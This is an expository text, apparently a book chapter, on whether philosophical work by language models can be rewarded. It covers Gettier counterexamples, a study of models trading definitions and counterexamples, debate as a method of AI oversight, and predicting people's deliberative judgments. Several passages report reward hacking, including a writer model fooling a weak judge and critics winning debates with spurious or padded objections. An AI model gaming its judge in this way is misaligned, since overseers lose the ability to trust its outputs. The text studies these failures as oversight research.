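In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't seem to know it, because its truth depends on coins he hasn't counted.

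The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that nearly all epistemologists now accept that such counterexamples exist. It also quotes one from about 770 by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage and then happen to find water under a rock at the same spot.

One natural repair adds a fourth condition, that the person didn't infer the belief from anything false. Smith inferred his from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so the repaired definition correctly implies that he doesn't know. But suppose Henry is driving through an area full of convincing fake barns, and he happens to look at the only real one. He believes it is a barn simply because he sees it. His belief meets all four conditions, yet he would have believed the same about any of the fakes. The standard view is that he doesn't know, so the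 repair fails too. Philosophers have proposed dozens of other repairs, and none has won wide acceptance.

### Three things to check

A counterexample to a definition that is too broad succeeds only if three things are true:

1. The case is possible.
2. It meets the stated conditions.
3. It doesn't fall under the concept.

A counterexample has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be real. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "animal with kidneys" is a bad definition of "animal with a heart", because there could be an animal with only one of the two. Smith's case is obviously possible, but philosophers disagree about whether some other cases are. Some argue against physical theories of consciousness by imagining zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experiences. Much of their disagreement with defenders of those theories is about whether zombies are possible.

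The second check is less mechanical than it looks, because the result depends on how one reads the conditions. Gettier assumes that a justified belief can be false, and that a person who is justified in believing something is also justified in believing what they deduce from it. Someone who thinks justification must guarantee truth can reply that Smith was never justified, so his case doesn't refute the original definition. Similarly, Henry may be relying on an unstated, false belief that whatever looks like a barn in that area is one. If that counts as inferring from something false, the repaired definition already excludes his case.

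The third check, whether Smith knows, relies on intuition because the details of the story don't settle it. A program couldn't look up the answer in a definition of knowledge without assuming what the case is meant to test. A programmer writes down the correct output before running a test, but here the only thing to compare an answer against is people's sense that Smith doesn't know. Philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases shift with the order of the cases, so verdicts on knowledge may also be unstable.

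### Do people agree that Smith doesn't know?

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most Western students denied that the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, but only 43% of East Asian and 39% of South Asian participants did. If this result were right, a counterexample could succeed in one culture and fail in another. But each Asian group had only 23 people, and everyone took the test in English.

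Stich later helped run larger studies that pointed the other way. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home from work. A hospital tells him it has a patient with her name, and he rushes there. The patient is another woman, but his wife is in a different hospital. When participants had to choose whether the person in the story knew or felt he knew but didn't actually know, between 65% and 95% chose the second answer, depending on the country and the story. When they were asked only whether he knew, at most 38% of the Bengali speakers said no. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the usual Bengali word for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe".

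*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, a larger study by Machery, Stich and colleagues, used the hospital story with 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. When asked the two-option question, at 23 of the sites, most people denied that Paul knew, usually by a large majority. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too few to support a conclusion. Answers to the plain question were much more mixed, and at five sites, including those in France and Italy, most people said that Paul did know. The two-option question may separate knowledge from mere confidence, as intended, but it may also encourage people to deny knowledge by suggesting that something is wrong.

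Both studies excluded people who thought the belief was unjustified, which makes sense because the case wouldn't test the definition for them. But only 245 of the 521 participants in the 2015 study remained after exclusions, so people may disagree about the second check as well as the third.

*Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compared Gettier cases with closely matched ordinary ones. More than 4,700 adults in 19 regions read three stories about someone identifying an object. Sometimes the person was right in the ordinary way, sometimes right only by luck because the object was surrounded by lookalikes, and sometimes wrong. The table shows how many participants said the person knew.

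| Story | Ordinary true belief | True by luck | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel sees a squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald sees a barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma picks a diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

In every story, luck made people less likely to say that the character knew, by 11 to 17 percentage points. But the choice of story had a larger effect. People were less likely to say that Emma knew in the ordinary version of her story than that Darrel knew in the lucky version of his, and no definition of knowledge in terms of truth, belief, justification and luck would predict that.

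Participants split evenly on the barn case, the one that refuted the repair. As an earlier chapter mentioned, even specialists in the theory of knowledge tend to say that people in similar cases do have knowledge. *Further Insights on Fake Barn Cases and Intuition Variation* tested whether laypeople disagree with philosophers because they imagine different details. The laypeople's answers changed little when the researchers tried to fill in those details.

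Widely shared verdicts are most like an answer key for questions about the meaning of ordinary words, and least like one in ethics. If nearly all competent speakers refuse to call something a sandwich, it probably isn't one, because the meaning of the word depends on how people use it. But if nearly everyone in a society thinks that slavery is just, they may all be wrong.

### Models playing the game

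Graduate students in philosophy sometimes pass the time by proposing definitions, looking for counterexamples and revising the definitions. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do the same for 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each concept, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for friend. One copy of a model described a case the definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition, and the two repeated these steps. The instructions told the models not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

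Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds, six times per concept. In 50-round games, three models from different companies took turns at random. Opus also judged the counterexamples. To check its verdicts, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of Opus's own games, without knowing which round each came from.

| Concept and disputed condition | Proposed counterexample | Humans who accepted it |
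|---|---|---|
| Game: people do it for fun | A stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it | 5 of 5 |
| Neighbour: lives in "close proximity" | A rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away | 0 of 5 |
| Accusing: saying that someone did something wrong | A mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again" | 3 of 5 |
| Game: has rules | Children's make-believe with no fixed rules | 1 of 5 |

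The neighbour case fails the second check, because two miles can be close in the countryside. The make-believe case depends on the third check, since most of the human raters didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. Opus accepted the case and claimed that developmental psychologists and game theorists would agree. The human raters more often gave a short intuitive verdict, such as "classic!"

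The human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples and Opus accepted 60%. Five raters each judged 60 cases, giving 300 human verdicts to compare with Opus's. Opus accepted a case that the human rejected in 96 of these comparisons, and rejected one that the human accepted in only 12. Human raters therefore agreed with Opus about 47% of the time when it accepted a counterexample and 90% of the time when it rejected one. These figures suggest that Opus would be useful for filtering out bad counterexamples, but that training on its approval would often reward bad ones.

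The humans didn't agree closely either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases, and two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree on about 56%. Pairs of humans had a Cohen's kappa between 0.10 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual humans, and 0.42 with their majority verdict. Drucker and Mahowald reasonably conclude that some counterexamples really are better than others. But this is far less agreement than one would expect about whether a program passes its tests, and the raters were all from one university.

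### Why longer games didn't help

In the 50-round games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples it judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Letting the models see earlier rounds made little difference.

The evidence that the definitions got longer is stronger than the evidence that they stopped improving. A falling share of valid counterexamples could mean that the definitions were getting better, since a perfect definition has none. The flat accuracy ratings suggest they weren't, but those ratings come from the same model that accepted too many counterexamples as valid. The study also had no comparison with people playing the game for 50 rounds.

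Invalid counterexamples probably caused many of the problems with the definitions. A model that receives one has to repair a fault that doesn't exist, usually by adding a clause. Drucker and Mahowald found that many repairs were lists of special cases. Some definitions also switched back and forth between versions. In Opus's games, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not merely know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. The models may also be biased toward longer definitions.

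### Proofs and theorems

Formal logic gives philosophy a more reliable verifier, although it checks less. In a manuscript dated 1970, the logician Kurt Gödel set out a proof of God's existence from axioms about "positive" properties. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the argument into a formal language and ran theorem provers on it, one of which showed that Gödel's assumptions contradict one another. The contradiction arises because his definition of an essence doesn't require a thing to have the property that is its essence. Dana Scott's version adds this requirement, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used computers to verify that its assumptions are consistent and that its conclusion follows. They also confirmed a known objection, that the axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true. A computer can't determine whether that consequence is absurd enough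 to justify rejecting an axiom.

Impossibility theorems have the same strengths and limits. Suppose ten people each have a level of well-being of 100. Many people find the following claims plausible:

- Adding people with good lives doesn't make things worse if it harms nobody.
- If the number of people stays the same, it is better for well-being to be equal and higher in total.
- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is better than the third.
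- Ten people at 100 are better off as a population than thousands whose lives are barely worth living.

Now add ten people at 20. The first claim implies that this is no worse, which we can read as "at least as good". The total is now 1,200. The second claim implies that it would be better if all 20 people had 65, for a total of 1,300. The third then implies that 20 people at 65 are better than ten at 100. After ten such rounds, with the population doubling and well-being falling by 35% each time, there are 10,240 people at about 1.3. By the same reasoning, this is better than where we started, which contradicts the fourth claim.

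A program can check every step of the proof, and a model that discovered a new result like this would have done real philosophy. But, as with the three claims about free will, the proof doesn't show which claim to give up. The theorem is also interesting only because each claim is plausible on its own. A model rewarded for every inconsistent set of claims could produce thousands of sets whose claims nobody would want to believe anyway.

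### Right answers in decision theory

DTBench separates the question of what a theory implies from the question of whether the theory is right. Its questions concern situations such as Newcomb's problem, in which a person's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of that person has done. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them. Cooper and colleagues report that Emery Cooper independently checked the answers to all 407 questions that count towards the score.

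One such question could be what evidential and causal decision theory recommend in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what you will get. Taking only the closed box gives an expected 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, while taking both gives 0.4 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $401,000, so it recommends taking one. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice causes. Your choice can't change the prediction, which has already been made, so this theory recommends taking both boxes and getting the extra $1,000. Everyone can agree on these answers, and that evidential decision theory would switch to both boxes if the predictor's accuracy fell below 50.05%.

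None of this settles which decision theory to follow. Epoch AI separately records how often a model's answers to the 130 unscored questions about attitudes match evidential decision theory. Random guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. A reward based on the scored questions would teach it very little, because nearly all its attempts would earn the same reward.

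### What a reward for counterexamples would teach

Rewarding a model for finding counterexamples would require a judge for the third check, and the model would learn where that judge is lenient. Opus was lenient about odd borderline cases, so a model trained on its verdicts would probably produce more of them. The model could also earn easy points by attacking weak definitions. The poker player is a valid counterexample to the claim that games are activities people do for fun, but it doesn't teach us much. Gettier's case mattered because it revealed a problem that affects many definitions at once. A reward of one point per valid counterexample would score the two equally. Raters in the Counterexample Game also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and Opus's scores correlated with the humans' at 0.59. A developer could therefore give more weight to important cases, but this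 would mean relying on another fallible judgment.

Linda Zagzebski described a recipe for making new Gettier cases. It starts with a justified belief that is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes it true. This works against any definition of knowledge whose conditions other than truth don't guarantee that the belief is true. The recipe was an insight when Zagzebski proposed it, but a model that had learned it could keep earning points for new counterexamples without any new insight.

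A model rewarded for definitions that survive attack would have different ways to cheat. It could define knowledge as "justified true belief, except in cases like Smith's", and add another exception after each attack. The instructions in the Counterexample Game ruled out mere lists of exceptions, but the definitions still became increasingly list-like. A model could also use vague conditions. If a friend is "someone with whom you have the right kind of bond", nobody can describe a case that clearly meets the condition but isn't friendship.

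Testing each definition on cases that the model hasn't seen, and on which nearly everyone agrees, would be a better safeguard than penalising length. A length penalty would discourage lists, but vague definitions are often short. An exception written to handle Smith's coins wouldn't help with the case of Paul's wife, and a vague definition would do badly if a separate judge had to apply it without using its own sense of the concept. The test would reward definitions that generalise, although only for cases that are easy to judge. It also wouldn't show that a definition explains anything, since "animal with kidneys" would pass every test on real animals as a definition of "animal with a heart".

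### Concepts that may have no definition

All of this assumes there is a definition to find. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no feature in common that makes them games. Chess resembles football in some ways and the card game patience in others, much as members of a family share various features without all sharing one. In reply, Bernard Suits defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Drucker and Mahowald disagree with each other about how likely it is that concepts like these have a single correct analysis. In their experiment, some concepts were consistently easier to attack than others, but this could reflect the concepts, the first definitions or the models' training data.

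Zagzebski and Timothy Williamson have argued that Gettier cases show that knowledge can't be analysed. Williamson treats knowledge as a basic concept and uses it to explain others, such as evidence. If he is right, the search for a fourth condition was a mistake, and a model could have continued it indefinitely while earning points for each repair.

Brian Weatherson takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that a simple and useful theory can be right even if it conflicts with some of our intuitions, so knowledge might be justified true belief after all. This resembles reflective equilibrium, in which a good principle can overrule a judgment about a case. Astronomers similarly adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excludes Pluto. A judge in the Counterexample Game who believed, as most people did then, that Pluto was a planet would have rejected that definition in the first round.

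## Does debate between AIs favour the better argument?

In the Counterexample Game, a model had to revise its definition even when the counterexample was bad, whereas a debate would have let it reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If one model's argument has a flaw that a human judge would miss, a second model of equal ability has a reason to point it out.

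### The rules

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The game is zero-sum, which means that one model gains exactly what the other loses, so neither profits from letting an error pass.

In the original proposal, the models choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign them opposite answers, so one model has to defend a false answer.

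Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when neither can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare all the world's destinations, because a debater who knew of a better one would have named it.

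The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar often has to invent further lies to support the first, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one of them. If the claim is true, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

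Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A judge working alone would have to test a million numbers. In a debate, Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which one. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

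Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with a modest amount of time can solve problems in the class P. If somebody proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can also solve problems in NP. A debate of many rounds extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

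The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes a judge suited to the problem, such as one that can test a number for primality without error. Nobody knows how to pick a judge who is always right about ethics. Even a judge who is right about 95% of the statements on which a debate might end could decide far fewer than 95% of debates correctly, because a dishonest debater will steer the debate towards the other 5%.

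Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral sentiments.

### Experiments with known answers

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two other programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal.

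Experiments with written debates came later. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and let judges give probabilities so they could express uncertainty. It notes that earlier debates of one or two turns hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool marked genuine quotations from the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

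They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone consultant became more persuasive. This is encouraging because it suggests that competition can make persuasiveness help judges find the truth. But a debater with the right answer could usually support it with quotations that the judge could trust.

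In philosophy, debaters have no hidden text to quote to the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used models as judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clear only on tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage.

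Two later experiments with human judges used questions on which many people hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

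| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without and with consultancy | Accuracy without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | Models | 48%, 54% | 48%, 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | People | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

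The gains are smaller in the last two rows. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges who read debates also started lower than those who talked to a consultant, and they ended not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Still, people with no access to a hidden text improved.

Debate had mixed effects on models acting as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After reading the debates, the copies with true beliefs became slightly more accurate, going from 91.4% to 93.4%, while the copies with false beliefs became less accurate, going from 13.1% to 8.1%. If a Kantian judge and a utilitarian judge responded like this, they would disagree more after a debate than before it.

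### Training with debate

These experiments used debate only to help a judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used it to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One copy of the model wrote a solution, another copy argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

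Without a critic, the writer learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that level. Training with a verifier reached 77.3%. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the writer answer the critic made up for this.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

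The answer key revealed the critic's tricks. If a critic won nearly every debate in philosophy, it would be harder to tell whether it was using tricks, because nearly every philosophical position does face serious objections.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Perfect debaters would find any flaw in an argument, but real ones may not. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

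Prime numbers again give the clearest example. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows she is wrong about some range, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a large enough number. If he picks a range at random, Alice will almost certainly be right about it.

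Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the two cases look much the same to the judge. Similarly, many philosophers are sure that Anselm's ontological argument, an attempt to derive God's existence from the idea of the greatest conceivable being, fails at some step, but they disagree about which. They are worse off than Bob, because they have no quick way to show that the conclusion is false.

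*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
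3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The program compares Bob's old probability for the claim with what his new ones imply. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

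Suppose Alice offers five subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can assign each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and the claim they jointly support a 0% chance. If Alice picks one subclaim and says that 80% is too low, she has an 80% chance of gaining 0.2 and a 20% chance of losing 0.8. She gains nothing on average, and can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

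Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that stops her from benefiting and needs only moderately more computation. (In July 2026 they corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.) But some honest arguments lose too. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority will still favour the drug even if a few of the studies are flawed.

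Philosophical arguments are often much less stable. Bob might give each of a deductive argument's ten premises a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is then 35% if his doubts are independent, and zero if he thinks exactly one is false. A philosopher might regard this as a fair warning about long arguments, but the protocol could also reject a sound argument.

### A debate about the repugnant conclusion

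World A has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100. World Z has 2,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being of 1. Total well-being is 1,000 billion in A and 2,000 billion in Z, so total utilitarianism implies that Z is better. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Suppose Alice argues that it refutes total utilitarianism, and Bob argues that it doesn't.

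Alice opens with the two totals. The judge can check them by multiplying, and Bob accepts them. Alice adds that Z is plainly not better than A. Bob replies that nobody can imagine 2,000 billion lives, so people shouldn't trust their intuitions about Z. Alice answers with a smaller case, comparing 10 people at 100 with 2,000 people at 1, and says the larger group still doesn't seem better off as a population. This reply is good because the judge can consider the smaller case without imagining billions of people.

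Bob then asks what Alice would replace the theory with. She proposes that a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above 10, which makes Z far worse than A. Bob points out that adding a person at 5, whose life is worth living, would then count as −5, and adding a person in torment, at −100, would count as −110. Adding 30 people at 5 (−150) would therefore be worse than adding one person in torment. The judge can check this arithmetic too, and Alice accepts it.

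Alice says she finds this easier to believe than that Z is better than A, and Bob says he finds it harder. They agree about everything the two theories imply, and neither has made a mistake that the other could expose. The judge has only her own sense of which implication is worse, whereas in the holiday debate she could look up how long it takes to get a passport, and in the primes debate she could test the last number.

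Alice and Bob could continue, perhaps by citing psychological evidence about how people respond to large numbers. The judge could check that evidence, but she would still have to decide how much it should weaken her intuition about Z. A realist can say that one debater is right, but the debate may not show which. Another judge who heard the same statements might reasonably choose the other side.

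Prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this difficulty, because it treats the human judgment in the last round as correct. So in training, a model that was free to choose its answer would learn to give whichever verdict most judges favoured.

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In this debate, such a debater might say that the case depends on which of two implications is harder to accept. That would be more informative than either verdict. But if this kind of answer won too easily, models would learn to give it to every question.

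### What tests on moral questions can measure

A few researchers have had models debate moral questions that have no answer key. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs of models gave verdicts and then had up to four rounds to agree. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66% of the dilemmas, while Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed immediately with each of them on about 53%. The researchers also measured how often each model changed its first verdict, but none of these figures shows whether a change was an improvement.

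*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the result in its title for debates on subjective moral questions, with another model as the judge. The judge's prior beliefs also played a significant part. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the debates about stories, where an answer key showed that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On a moral question, which has no answer key, a model might argue better for its own view because the view has better support, or because its training data contains more examples of defending it.

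Even without an answer key, researchers can measure several things:

- Whether the judge settles. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still reverses it at the end, the debate isn't working.
- Whether judges who began on opposite sides move closer together.
- Whether the verdict stays the same when the debaters swap sides or speak in a different order.

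A debate that fails these tests gives a poor training signal, but a debate can also pass them all because one side has a misleading argument that persuades everyone. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical analysis, defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer. Nobody can calculate that distance for a debate about the repugnant conclusion. In ethics, researchers can count changes of mind but can't separate the harmful ones from the helpful ones, which they could do in the COVID-19 experiment.

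### Objections or verdicts

The debate between Alice and Bob may not have settled anything, but it produced good arguments. The smaller version of the comparison answers a common reply to the repugnant conclusion, and the case of the person in torment is a serious objection to Alice's alternative. LMCA's raters could score both arguments, and the replies would give them the context that Cooper and colleagues consider helpful. For instance, Bob's point about large numbers looks stronger to someone who hasn't read Alice's answer.

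A developer could use debate to produce objections and replies, ignore who won, and reward single statements instead of whole debates. Irving and colleagues consider a similar variant and note that single statements may be harder to judge, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. The opposite may be true in philosophy, where a reader can often recognise a strong objection in a debate that has no clear winner.

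Even if single statements were rewarded, a critic could still exploit the raters by learning to write objections that merely look strong, as the critics in mathematics did. An objection should therefore score lower if the other side's reply answers it. The developer would also need many debates on each question. In the original game, a debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so each debate follows only one line of argument. Alice and Bob, for example, never discussed whether well-being can be added up across people, which might be the better objection to total utilitarianism.

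## Can judgments people reach after deliberation serve as the target?

A debate judge who gives a verdict on the repugnant conclusion after reading one exchange might change her mind if she had a week to think, read the relevant psychology and argue with colleagues. A developer could therefore reward a model for matching the judgments people would reach after this kind of deliberation, instead of their first reactions.

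*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) illustrates the difference between quick and deliberative judgments with video lectures. A website can count clicks and likes, which mostly record quick impressions. A student would rather know what someone thought of a lecture after hours of checking the lecturer's sources, because a lecture can seem useful at first and turn out to be full of errors.

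### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers have long used idealised judgment to explain what makes moral claims true. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, favours nobody and is consistent. Ideal-adviser theories, such as Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person, appeal to what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you as you are now. For example, that version of you would have no wish to read a map, since she already knows the way, but she might well advise you to read one.

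In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The same question applies to the ideal observer. If she approves of acts because they are right, her approval is evidence of a separate fact, but if her approval makes them right, there is no such fact for her to get wrong.

Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goals through idealised judgment. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise goal. He starts from a mathematical model of one person's brain, in a setting where that person spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI then pursues whatever they decide. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and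 very hard to compute. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital, he makes do with a few days of reflection. You spend them on a question, and you may consult an oracle that instantly gives your considered judgment on any other question, meaning whatever you would have concluded about it by the same process. If J stands for the oracle's answers and R(J) for the answers you reach with its help, J is your considered judgment when

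J = R(J)

so that further reflection changes nothing. To find out whether White can win from some chess position, for example, you would ask about each position White could move to. Those answers depend on later positions, and the chain ends in positions where someone is already checkmated. You could get the right answer without ever thinking for more than a few days about any one position.

The equation can have several solutions. Suppose you decide whether eating pigs is wrong by asking whether pigs have rights, and decide whether pigs have rights by asking whether eating them is wrong. Answering "yes" to both questions satisfies the equation, and so does answering "no" to both. Christiano also describes a worse solution, an answer that causes anyone who reads it to repeat it in reply to every other question. He thinks something that extreme is unlikely, because people can answer some questions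 directly and check their reasoning in great detail.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

No developer could arrange days of deliberation for every answer a model writes in training. A cheaper procedure would be:

1. Panels deliberate on a sample of questions.
2. Other people give quick judgments on many more questions.
3. The developer trains a predictor on both, to guess what a panel would conclude.
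4. The predictor's guesses supply the reward.
5. New panels deliberate on a random sample of questions, and the developer compares their verdicts with the guesses.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a similar arrangement for supervising machines. The system consults a person about perhaps 0.001% of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. Because people decide so few cases, they can take much longer over each one. Christiano suggests that even a whole democracy could take the person's place.

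Evans and colleagues tested the third step on questions unrelated to philosophy. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. One was to judge claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. The other was to judge politicians' statements using a search engine. On the quantity task, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and then another three minutes. The table shows how far various methods' predictions were from people's final judgments, measured by average squared error.

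| Method of prediction | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, with all the slow judgments in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Know the truth, and predict that everyone is certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Removing nearly all the slow judgments did little harm to the predictions, but people's fast and slow judgments were so similar that the experiment hardly tested the idea. Evans and colleagues say the dataset is unlikely to be useful for this purpose. The best methods also ignored the wording of the questions and relied on other judgments of the same questions, so they couldn't have predicted judgments of a question nobody had answered. Current language models can read the questions and might do much better.

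The last row shows that a program that knew every answer, and expected people to know them too, did worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. A model rewarded for matching a panel likewise loses marks for giving the right answer to a moral question when the panel hasn't found it, and a better predictor wouldn't fix this problem.

### Auditing the predictor

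Suppose the predictor matches 90 out of 100 new panels on yes-or-no questions. With a sample that small, its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The developer also needs to know how often two panels agree on the same question. If they agree 80% of the time, and all the questions are equally contested, a predictor that always picked the more common verdict would match a new panel only about 89% of the time, so a score of 90 would be as good as anyone could expect.

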